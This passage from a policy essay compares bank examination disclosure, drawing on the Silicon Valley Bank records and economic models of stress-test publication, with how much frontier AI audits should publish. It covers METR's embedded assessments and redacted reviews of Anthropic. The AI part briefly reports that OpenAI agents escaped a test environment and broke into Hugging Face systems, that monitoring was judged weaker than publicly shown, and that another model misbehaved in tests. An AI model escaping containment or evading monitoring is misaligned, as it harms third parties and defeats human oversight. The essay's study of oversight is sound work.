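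Other Federal Reserve staff understood the danger better than the examiners' letters suggest. The June 2022 list and the February 2023 briefing both linked the bank to large unrealized losses. A rule requiring supervisors to publish only their findings would have left out these warnings.

### What earlier publication might have done

The best time to publish would have been November 2021, when examiners sent the liquidity letter. Interest rates had not yet risen, and the bank still had hedges that protected its income against an increase. Investors might have pressed the bank to borrow for longer terms, rely less on uninsured deposits or keep the hedges, which it removed between March and July 2022. Publication would have embarrassed the bank, but depositors had less reason to run then because it could still absorb its losses.

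By late 2022, publication would have been much more dangerous. If the Federal Reserve had announced in September that the bank was $18 billion short in its own liquidity test, uninsured depositors would have had an obvious reason to withdraw their money, and the reaction to the March 8 announcement suggests they might have done so quickly. An earlier run might still have cost less if the losses were smaller, but the bank's customers would have had no more warning than they did in March.

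Publishing CAMELS ratings could have made matters worse in a different way. Until August 2022, investors would have seen a composite rating of 2 and a liquidity rating of 1. Even after the downgrade, the liquidity rating was a satisfactory 2. These ratings would probably have reassured some depositors, who might have left even more money in the bank.

Publicity might also have changed the examiners' decisions. Kleymenova and Tomy found that supervisors acted sooner once their formal orders became public. At Silicon Valley Bank, though, examiners were already reluctant to reverse a recent rating, and reversing a published one would have been more embarrassing.

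Supervisors could also have acted more forcefully in private. The bank responded to confidential criticism by hiring new risk officers and building a new liquidity test, although it weakened the test's assumptions when it failed the test. A firm private order to raise money in early 2022 could have brought many of the benefits of publication with less risk of a run.

### Signature Bank and First Republic

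The FDIC supervised the two other large banks that failed that spring. It published its review of Signature Bank on the same day that the Federal Reserve published its review of Silicon Valley Bank. Both agencies blamed poor governance and risk management, particularly of liquidity, according to JD Supra. Signature had also grown fast and relied on large uninsured deposits, many of them from cryptocurrency companies. FDIC supervisors were slow to issue reports and did not get the bank's managers to fix known problems, according to News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*.

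The FDIC's review of First Republic followed in September 2023. That bank had fewer uninsured deposits and less interest-rate risk than the other two, and Tarullo thinks it might have survived if they had not failed first. Its examination file would be less useful for explaining its failure, because much of the cause lay at other banks.

Tarullo regrets that the FDIC released no original supervisory documents for either bank. Readers of its reviews must rely on the agency's own account of its mistakes. California's regulator, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank jointly with the Federal Reserve, published its own report on May 8, according to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023).

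### The argument over who was to blame

Original documents matter because reviewers may have a stake in the conclusions. Barr's review partly blamed looser rules after 2018 and pressure on examiners to reduce the burden on banks, but acknowledged that no formal policy had required examiners to be more lenient. Michelle Bowman, who had voted for some of the looser rules as a governor, later succeeded Barr as vice chair and commissioned another review from Starling, an outside firm. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the first review as rushed and limited in scope.

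In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, called Starling's new review potentially wasteful. She also questioned Starling's links to Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Federal Reserve when it loosened the rules. The letter cites a Politico report that Starling had struggled to obtain documents and speak to former officials. Starling's preliminary report in September 2026 assessed three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*).

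Bowman's account has changed in emphasis. In February 2026, Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve had "missed the financial vulnerabilities" at the bank, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) reported that by October, Bowman said supervisors had known of the main weaknesses at least nine months before the failure. The released documents partly support both statements. Internal reports identified the bank's bond losses nine months before it failed, but examiners did not treat the losses as an urgent threat in their letters.

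### Release after failure as a disclosure rule

Publishing a bank's file after it fails cannot cause a run on that bank. It also does little to make managers at healthy banks less candid, because they don't expect their banks to fail. But managers at a bank close to failure might become more guarded, since shareholders could use the published file to sue them.

The main benefit of publishing the records is accountability. The public learned, for example, that the Federal Reserve's board staff had rated the San Francisco Reserve Bank's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022, a few months before Silicon Valley Bank, which its examiners supervised, failed. The public also learned that staff had told Silicon Valley Bank in 2021 to expect a memorandum of understanding about technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

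Secrecy may have made it easier for supervisors to repeat old mistakes. After the 2008 crisis, two internal reviews found that supervisors often identified problems without demanding that banks fix them quickly. The Federal Reserve never formally completed either review, and both circulated mostly inside the agency. But publication does not guarantee reform, since the agency's inspector general published a similar finding in a 2011 report on 35 failed banks, and examiners still made the same mistake at Silicon Valley Bank a decade later.

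The law requires only limited disclosure after a bank fails. Since 1991, a bank regulator's inspector general has had to report on any failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. This requirement did not cover Washington Mutual, the largest bank ever to fail in the United States, because JPMorgan Chase took over its deposits and the fund suffered no material loss. The inspectors general also publish their own accounts rather than the underlying examination reports.

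Publishing only the files of failed banks can also mislead. Suppose ten banks each have 31 open findings and one fails. Someone who reads only that bank's file will think the findings were a clear sign that it would fail, although the other nine survived. Tarullo adds that hindsight can make reasonable decisions look foolish.

### Routine and delayed release

Publishing files from surviving banks would correct this bias. Mehran and Spatt's proposal to publish ratings would do so immediately, but Silicon Valley Bank's ratings would have been falsely reassuring. Hoenig's plan to disclose significant findings would have worked better here, because it could have covered the November 2021 liquidity letter. But supervisors would then have had to publish equally serious findings in late 2022, which might have started a run.

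A delay would reduce that risk. But under the 25-year limit that the OCC has proposed for its own records, a letter from November 2021 would stay secret until November 2046, too late to hold most of the responsible officials to account. A two-year delay, like the one for central-bank loans, would have made the letter public in November 2023. That would have been too late to help the bank's depositors, but the public could have compared the letter with those sent to similar banks that survived.

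Examination findings differ from loans because a bank may leave a problem unfixed for years. Seven of Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings were more than two years old when it failed, and all seven concerned technology, data or vendors. If supervisors had published every finding after two years, they would have revealed unfixed weaknesses that hackers might exploit, while the liquidity findings were still secret. Supervisors could instead start the two years when a bank fixes the problem, but the slowest banks would then keep their findings secret longest. A final deadline for publication, with exceptions for security weaknesses, would limit that advantage.

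## When disclosure steadies banks and when it harms them

Depositors withdrew money from banks named on the 1932 lists of borrowers, but publishing the 2009 stress test results seems to have reassured creditors. In most economists' models of disclosure, whether publishing supervisors' information helps or hurts banks depends on how sound investors think the average bank is, and on whether anyone will put money into the banks that turn out to be weak.

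### How information can destroy insurance

More information can't hurt a person who decides alone, because they can ignore it. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) traces this idea to a 1951 theorem by David Blackwell. The paper explains that the idea fails for banks because managers change their behavior when they know what the public will see, and because depositors care about what other depositors will do.

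*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) identified another way that information can do harm. Suppose ten banks each have $60 million of capital, and one of them will lose $100 million next year, but nobody knows which. If they agree to share the loss, each pays $10 million and all ten survive. If a supervisor names the unlucky bank before they agree, the other nine have no reason to take part, and the tenth fails. The announcement doesn't change the size of the loss, but it prevents the banks from insuring against it. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect.

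Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge, which is early news of something that would become known anyway, from discovery of something that would otherwise stay hidden. News of an unavoidable loss is foreknowledge. An examiner's finding that a bank has never planned for falling office rents is more like a discovery, because the bank can still act on it. Jaffe and Rubinstein, replying to Hirshleifer, agreed that producing new public information had no social value in his simple market, but found that spreading information someone already held did have value. Examination findings often include facts that the bank's managers already know.

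### Three banks and one supervisor

The Hirshleifer effect is a reason for supervisors to stay silent, but in a crisis, silence can stop investors from funding any bank. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013) models both dangers. In the model, a supervisor can forecast part of what a bank's assets will be worth, and the rest is chance. If the assets end up below a critical value, the bank suffers an extra loss, perhaps because depositors run. It can avoid that risk by selling the assets for a fixed price, but investors will pay only the average value of the assets at all the banks that look the same to them.

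A simplified version has three banks. Investors fund a bank if they expect its assets to be worth at least 1. They know the three banks' asset values but not which bank has which.

| | Good times | Bad times |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the three banks | 1.3, 1.1 and 0.7 | 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7 |
| Average | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Banks funded if the supervisor stays silent | 3 | 0 |
| Banks funded if it publishes every value | 2 | 1 |
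| Banks funded if it gives the best two a "pass" | 2 | 2 |

In good times, the weakest bank keeps its funding without disclosure because investors treat it as average. It would lose that funding if its value were published, which is the Hirshleifer effect again. In bad times, no bank keeps its funding without disclosure, and only the strongest does under full disclosure. If the two strongest banks receive the same passing grade, investors value each at their average of 1.05, so both keep their funding. The strongest bank's surplus of 0.2 covers the second bank's shortfall of 0.1, but the remaining 0.1 can't cover the third bank's shortfall of 0.3.

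With more banks, the supervisor could use up this remainder. If there were 100 banks of each kind in bad times, it could pass every bank worth 1.2 or 0.9 and 33 of those worth 0.7, and the average would still be 1. More than half of the banks that passed would be worth less than 1. Investors would lose nothing on average, but they would learn very little about any particular bank from a pass.

The supervisor also has to choose which weak banks to pass. Goldstein and Leitner compare them by:

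benefit for each unit of help = chance the bank would fall below 1 without help ÷ amount by which its forecast value is below 1

If the random part of a bank's value follows a normal distribution, this ratio is highest for banks just below 1, so a simple pass mark works. With some other distributions, the supervisor would do best to pass the weakest banks and fail those in the middle. A real supervisor would probably find that rule hard to defend in public.

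The example so far assumes that banks know no more about their own values than investors do. A strong bank that knows its own value may refuse to sell its assets at the average price. Suppose that staying above 1 is worth an extra 0.5 to the bank worth 1.3, and that it has a 10% chance of falling below 1 without protection. It would then accept no less than 1.3 − 10% × 0.5 = 1.25 for its assets. It would turn down the average price of 1.03, and the two remaining banks, worth 0.9 on average, would lose their funding, so disclosing nothing can fail even in good times. Goldstein and Leitner find that a supervisor generally has to disclose more when banks know their own condition, often by using several grades instead of a pass and a fail.

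### Whether investors believe the supervisor

These results assume that investors believe the supervisor, and that the supervisor keeps to a rule it chose before seeing the banks' values. Both are hard to guarantee. Once a pass can save a bank, the supervisor will be tempted to pass the bank worth 0.7 as well. If investors expect that, they will value a bank that passes at only 0.93 and won't fund any of them.

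Even the successful US test of 2009 did not follow this sequence. Hennessey quoted a Wall Street Journal report that regulators were already giving banks their results but had not decided how much to publish. Investors could reasonably have suspected that the decision would depend on how bad the results were.

*Rollover risk and stress test credibility* presents a model in which a supervisor can bias its stress test results but loses something by doing so. The more it would lose, the more investors trust it. A trusted supervisor may be able to prevent failures by biasing the combined figure for all banks. A supervisor with little credibility cannot stop a general run this way and has to release results bank by bank, which causes runs on some of them. In the good-times example, a trusted supervisor could announce the true average of 1.03, and investors would fund all three banks. If investors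 distrusted the supervisor, it might have to disclose each bank's value, and the weakest bank would lose its funding.

### When disclosure is itself bad news

Banks that borrow for short periods depend on creditors to renew their loans. *Transparency in the Financial System* (Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta, 2015) models how publishing information about individual banks affects whether creditors renew. Creditors who know nothing about a particular bank judge it by the state of the whole banking system. Publication saves strong banks in a crisis, when creditors would otherwise abandon every bank, but causes runs on weak banks in normal times, when creditors would otherwise renew their loans to all of them. The supervisor should therefore publish more in a crisis.

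If it follows that policy, however, publication tells everyone that times are bad. This tempts the supervisor to stay silent. Suppose that investors in the three-bank example no longer know whether times are good or bad and put the chance of good times at 60%. If they trusted the supervisor to announce passes whenever times were bad, they would take silence as good news and fund all three banks. But a supervisor that saw bad times could exploit this trust by staying silent, because silence would fund three banks and the passes only two. Investors who expect this will value the average silent bank at:

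60% × 1.03 + 40% × 0.93 = 0.99

They will then fund none of the banks, even when times are good. Bouvard and colleagues call this a commitment problem and find that it can make the banking system too opaque.

Something similar may have happened in 2020, when the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from a test of how they would cope with the Covid-19 pandemic. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti predicted in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that this would weaken the tests' credibility. Forecasts were unusually uncertain that year, which could have been a reason to withhold the results, but investors had no way to rule out the worst explanation.

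Publishing on a fixed schedule keeps a release from revealing how worried the supervisor is. *Disclosures, Rollover Risk and Debt Runs*, which models a bank's debt over time, recommends that regulators commit to disclosure unless banks are very opaque. But the supervisor must then also publish in good times, when withholding results might protect a weak bank. This has done little harm in the annual US stress tests so far, probably because few banks have failed them. If every bank is worth more than 1, investors will fund them all whether or not the supervisor publishes anything.

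### Why depositors can overreact to public information

A depositor who privately believes that a bank is sound may still withdraw if a published report will frighten others. Goldstein and Sapra explain this with a 2002 model by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin. Each person combines a private estimate of the bank's condition with a public one, and also tries to match what everyone else does. The weight each person gives the private estimate is:

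private weight = *b* × (1 − *r*) ÷ (*b* × (1 − *r*) + *a*)

Here *b* is the precision of the private estimate, *a* is the precision of the public one, and *r* measures how much people care about matching others, from 0 to 1. If the two estimates are equally precise and *r* is 0, each gets half the weight. If *r* is 0.5, the public estimate gets two thirds of the weight, although it is no more accurate. A mistake in a published figure therefore does more damage than the same mistake in a private one.

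Some evidence for this comes from Argentina. Until 1998, its public credit registry gave lenders information only about borrowers whose total debts exceeded $200,000. The registry then announced that it would include about 540,000 smaller borrowers. In a study that Goldstein and Sapra summarize, lenders who already had bad news about one of these borrowers lent that borrower less after the announcement. They had learned nothing new about the borrower, but they knew that other lenders soon would.

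Overreaction is most likely at banks with short-term debts, assets that are hard to sell and many small creditors. Goldstein and Sapra suggest that supervisors publish only combined results when they aim to keep the whole system stable. They also suggest that supervisors who publish a bank's bad result announce how the bank will fix the problem. Publishing only combined results works poorly in a crisis. In the bad-times example, a combined figure of 0.93 would confirm investors' fears, and no bank would get funding. Goldstein and Sapra acknowledge elsewhere that supervisors must separate some bad banks from the rest before investors will return.

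### Why public money allows more disclosure

In *Runs versus Lemons*, Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2017) explain why a government with strong finances can risk revealing more about its banks. The "lemons", a term for bad products that buyers can't distinguish from good ones, are weak banks in this model. Lenders who fear lending to a weak bank may charge so much interest that sound banks stop borrowing.

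Suppose there are 120 banks, half of them sound. A sound bank expects to earn 20% on its new loans to customers, so it won't pay more than 20% to borrow. It always repays, but a weak bank repays only half the time. Lenders who can't tell the banks apart expect to get their money back 75% of the time, so they must charge 33% to break even (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33). At that rate, the sound banks stop borrowing. They will borrow again only if lenders can identify a group in which at least two thirds of the banks are sound, because the break-even rate for that group is 20% or less.

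Suppose also that depositors run on any group in which fewer than a third of the banks are sound. The government could sort the banks in two ways:

| | Cautious disclosure | Bold disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Upper group | 40 sound, 20 weak | 60 sound, 30 weak |
| Lower group | 20 sound, 40 weak | 30 weak |
| Sound banks that can afford to borrow | 40 | 60 |
| Banks that face a run | 0 | 30 |

Bold disclosure gets all the sound banks borrowing again but exposes 30 weak ones to runs. A government that can afford to guarantee the weak banks' deposits can prevent those runs, so it has more reason to disclose boldly. A government with little money may have to disclose cautiously and subsidize lending instead. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues find that the poorer government can even spend more on average, because the richer one's disclosures may make a bailout unnecessary.

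The US test of 2009 fits this account, since the Treasury offered money to every bank with a capital gap and only one of the 19 tested banks used it. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues also use their model to explain Europe's weak test in 2010 and its stricter asset review in 2014. By 2014 the euro area had a joint rescue fund, and the European Central Bank (ECB) had promised to buy troubled governments' bonds if necessary. But this backing may not be the main reason for the stricter review, because the ECB also had its own reputation to protect.

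Ireland is a better comparison because the same country acted differently within a year. It gave Allied Irish Banks a passing result on its stress test in July 2010, before it had outside help, but published a large shortfall in March 2011, when its rescue program could cover the gap. Using an outside firm may also have helped, because Faria-e-Castro and colleagues regard hiring consultants as a way for a government to commit to not altering the results.

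Governments can also use public money to help weak banks without identifying them. In the bad-times example, openly filling the two weak banks' gaps would cost 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. If the government divided 0.2 equally among all three banks and kept their values secret, the average would rise to 1 and investors would fund them all. This costs half as much because the strongest bank's surplus covers the rest, but it works only if that bank agrees to take part.

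Goldstein and Leitner point out that the US government did something similar in 2008, when it put capital into nine large institutions of differing strength. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later told the rescue program's inspector general that officials had included them all to avoid marking any one bank as weak. But seven months later, regulators published stress test results that named the banks with capital gaps.

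### How the cases compare

| Case | What supervisors or officials published, and about whom | How soon | Backstop | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of borrowers, 1932 | Names and loan sizes of banks that borrowed from a rescue agency | Three to five weeks after the loans, for the first list | Loans from the agency, but no deposit insurance | Named banks lost deposits, and fewer new banks applied |
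| New York balance sheets, 1933 | Nothing about state banks, while national banks kept publishing | Withheld until 1935 | A promise that only solvent banks had reopened | Deposits fell slightly less at state banks in 1933 |
| Formal orders since 1989 | Problems and required corrections at one weak bank | Normally once final | Deposit insurance up to a limit | Some deposits left, without a general panic, and supervisors acted sooner |
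| US stress test, 2009 | Projected losses and capital gaps at 19 large banks | About two weeks after the banks received them | Treasury capital for any bank with a gap | Banks raised $100 billion, and insuring their debt became cheaper |
| European stress test, 2010 | Projected capital and government bond holdings at 91 banks | At the end of the test | National governments, some of them weak | Ireland had to rescue banks that had passed |
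| Irish stress test, 2011 | Losses by type of loan at four banks | At the end of the test | Up to €35 billion from a rescue program | Private investors bought part of one bank, and the state supported the rest |
| European asset review and stress test, 2014 | Corrected asset values and projected capital at 130 banks | At the end of the test | National governments, with euro-area support | Twelve of the 25 banks that failed had already raised enough capital |
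| Central-bank loans since 2010 | Each borrower's name and loan terms | 24 to 27 months after the loan | The loan itself | Banks remained reluctant to borrow |
| Resolution plan letters, 2016 | Faults in eight large banks' plans for their own failure | The year after the plans | None specific to the letters | Four of the five banks with deficiencies met the deadline, and depositors stayed |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Examination reports, ratings and letters | Seven weeks after it failed | Not needed for the release | The public could judge the supervisors |

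The models help explain why silence worked in New York in 1933. After the government's promise about reopened banks, depositors had reason to think the average one was sound. The same is true in the good-times example, where publication can only hurt the weakest bank.

The 1932 lists did a different kind of damage. Emergency lending to banks is a form of insurance, and publishing the borrowers' names made it riskier to use. Goldstein and Leitner note that during the 2008 crisis the Federal Reserve published stress test results but not the names of banks that used its special lending programs. Their model can justify both choices, because the test results helped investors distinguish between banks, while the names might have discouraged banks from borrowing.

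Formal orders are harder to explain because they single out weak banks, often during a crisis and without any special offer of capital, so the models would predict runs. Deposit insurance, a permanent backstop for most households, is the most likely reason that panics did not follow.

### What the models leave out

The models mostly hold the supervisor's information fixed and vary only how much of it is released, so they explain little about how publication changes supervisors' behavior. Yet supervisors acted sooner once the public could see their formal orders. A supervisor who knows that its estimate of 0.7 will be published might check it more carefully, or might round it up to avoid a dispute with the bank.

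Goldstein and Sapra discuss this effect in words and call it "supervisory discipline". They suggest that the 2009 test may have succeeded more because supervisors had to explain in advance what a bank needed to pass and what would happen if it didn't than because of the test's figures. No one has separated the two effects, because the figures and the explanations were part of the same test.

Supervisors can also be wrong about a bank. In the simplest versions of these models, the supervisor's forecast is correct on average, but Allied Irish Banks' pass in 2010 and Silicon Valley Bank's last liquidity rating were both too favorable. If a supervisor mistakenly published 1.1 for a bank worth 0.7, money would flow to a weak bank. Banks also respond to disclosure by telling examiners less, as in Prescott's model, or by gaming the test, as in Leitner and Williams's.

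The three-bank example also counts every weak bank that keeps its funding as a success, regardless of what the bank does next. Silicon Valley Bank had another year or more because its problems were not disclosed, but it did not use the time to fix them. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, accounts that recorded mortgages at their original value hid the losses caused by rising interest rates. Goldstein and Sapra think market values would have exposed those losses much earlier and made the crisis cheaper to resolve. If a bank worth 0.7 keeps its funding because of nondisclosure and is worth 0.5 a year later, the nondisclosure has added 0.2 to the eventual loss.

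## Which frontier AI audit findings to publish

In a frontier AI audit, outsiders use non-public information to assess a leading AI developer's models or safety practices. Bank examiners have a legal right to such information, and their agency decides how much of it to release. AI evaluators mostly depend on contracts with the developers they assess for access, and those contracts also determine what they may publish.

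### Negotiating the right to publish

Most outside evaluators have tested AI models remotely, with the kind of access that customers have. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reveals little about how a developer uses and controls its models internally. In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and can use its internal systems, read its documents and question its staff, much as an employee could.

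METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks testing some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the limits of that investigation. Three researchers had six days to investigate seven agreed questions, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

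In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. Another person told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk.

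*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that until at least October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that demand. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said it normally cuts confidential details and that evaluators are free to tell readers if the cuts were substantial.

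On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic may demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

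Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to that of resident examiners at large banks. METR can publish its conclusions, whereas bank examiners need their agency's permission to publish a report. However, METR depends on Anthropic for access, while examiners can demand documents.

### Two reviews with different redactions

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its original review of one report and an updated version, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

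Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August, and the public version leaves out some material that METR could read. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue the wrong goals, low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review predated the October terms, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing.

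Redactions removed much more of the evidence from a more intensive assessment. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it had announced in October for the embedded team. METR kept the right to say where redactions mattered, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

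*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it wrote in private. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

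Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The public sections of banks' resolution plans have the same weakness because they describe a strategy but omit the figures needed to test it. METR's table improves on those plans by at least showing readers which conclusions depend on hidden evidence.

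### What laws and governments require

Legal requirements are newer and less detailed than these contracts. An Illinois law, SB 315, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance. The audits begin in 2028, and summaries will be published. A developer with dangerous models could still pass by complying with the law, much as a bank can meet every capital rule and still be vulnerable to a run.

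The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Goyal and colleagues note that proposed federal legislation in the United States, including the FRONTIER Act, would also require audits of leading developers.

The US government has disclosed little. The White House has not published its framework for testing leading models, and the federal testing center has paused its public reports. By contrast, in August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of how an Anthropic model had misbehaved during the institute's tests.

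### Proposals for reporting and supervision

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure:

| Level | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that an assessment took place | No public accountability |
| Statement | Who assessed whom, when and for what purpose | Readers may mistake taking part for being safe |
| Summary report | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Readers cannot check the evidence |
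| Detailed report | Methods, evidence and reasoning as well | More risk of exposing secrets or weaknesses |

Routine bank examinations come closest to the second level, because the public knows that they happen but doesn't know their findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend the fourth level for AI, with detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could correct factual errors and redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. The evaluator would keep control of the text and state whether any redaction affected its conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted, explain why it rejected any others and report on its progress.

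They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block a report as long as the public learned that the assessment had happened. This might persuade reluctant developers to take part. But developers would have most reason to use the clause when the findings were bad, so the public would see detailed reports of good results but learn only that an assessment had happened when the results were poor. Charnock and colleagues recommend guarantees that developers cannot block publication.

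*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) allows for less public detail. Auditors could publish summarized or redacted reports and give the full versions to the company's executives and board and, in some cases, to regulators. Each report would state one of four assurance levels, which indicate how thoroughly the auditors could check the company's claims. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

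Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that auditors are ready to issue verdicts. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If experts cannot yet agree on what the evidence means, the evidence is more useful than a short verdict from one evaluator. This is a stronger argument for detailed reports than accountability alone, because other researchers could use the evidence to develop better methods.

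A government could also supervise AI developers as it does banks. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes a law banning developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, question staff and attend meetings. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a license. Wills acknowledges that supervisors could become too deferential, use their discretion arbitrarily or attract hackers. He does not say what they should publish. The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation would work, and that frontier AI meets this test.

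Charnock and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, by Werbach and Conti-Brown, among those arguing that AI oversight could learn from industries with on-site inspection. Conti-Brown has also criticized the secrecy of bank supervision, and AI overseers could adopt bank examiners' powers without their confidentiality rules.

### How AI developers differ from banks

The comparisons with AI from here on are inferences from the banking evidence, except where a named source makes the point. The economists who studied these banking cases were not writing about AI.

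The most important difference is that AI developers have no depositors who might run. A business that uses an AI model loses little when another customer leaves. A bad audit finding could still reduce a developer's sales or make it harder to raise money, and Reuters notes that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations may soon sell shares to the public. But the finding is unlikely to destroy a sound developer within days, so the strongest argument for keeping bank examinations secret mostly does not apply to AI audits.

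An uninsured depositor who reads a bad report on a bank can move their money elsewhere, but someone whose computer an AI agent breaks into may never have been the developer's customer and so can't protect themselves by leaving. Publishing a finding protects such people only if somebody else acts on it, such as a government, a large customer or the operator of a system that the agent might attack. Evaluators should therefore write partly for those readers, and sometimes warn them privately before publishing.

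AI developers often choose their evaluators, whereas most banks cannot choose or dismiss their examiners. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) rejects the comparison with bank supervisors because METR has social ties to the industry and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

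Gyges is right about authority, but an evaluator without legal powers can still inform the public if its contract protects its right to publish. Without those powers, AI evaluators depend more on publication than bank examiners do, who can force a bank to change in private. Readers therefore need to know who paid for an assessment, what access the evaluators had and who could edit the report.

Candor may also be harder to secure. In the earlier calculation, confessing a problem was worthwhile for a bank because of the penalty for hiding it. A developer that faces no penalty does at least as well by keeping quiet, even if evaluators are likely to find the problem. Many developers would be more honest than that, because they want help fixing their models or fear losing the public's trust. Still, a voluntary system gives them less reason to be frank than a law that punishes deception, and publication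 gives them more to lose by being frank.

Trade secrets are harder to assess from outside. Banks also wanted to keep details of their resolution plans from rivals. In AI, technical details might help rivals build dangerous models sooner, so secrecy could protect the public as well as the developer. But a developer could make this argument about almost any technical evidence. One remedy would be to put an expiry date on each redaction. The Federal Reserve publishes details of its loans to banks after about two years, and much of the evidence redacted in 2026 might lose its commercial value sooner.

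The banking precedents suggest a different rule for each kind of finding:

| Kind of finding | Closest banking precedent | What the precedent favors |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized test results | Published stress tests | Figures for each developer, on a fixed schedule |
| Weaknesses not yet fixed | Matters requiring attention (MRAs) | Private notice first, then publication after a fix or a deadline |
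| Overall ratings | CAMELS ratings | Reasons and an expiry date with any grade |
| Binding decisions | Formal enforcement orders | Prompt publication, with the reasons |
| Incident reviews | Silicon Valley Bank's examination file | Early publication, with original records |

### Standardized test results

Evaluators could give several developers' models the same tasks and score them the same way, much as supervisors test large banks against the same hypothetical recession. Since 2009, investors have learned something from each US bank's published results and have not started runs in response. That record supports publishing scores for each developer.

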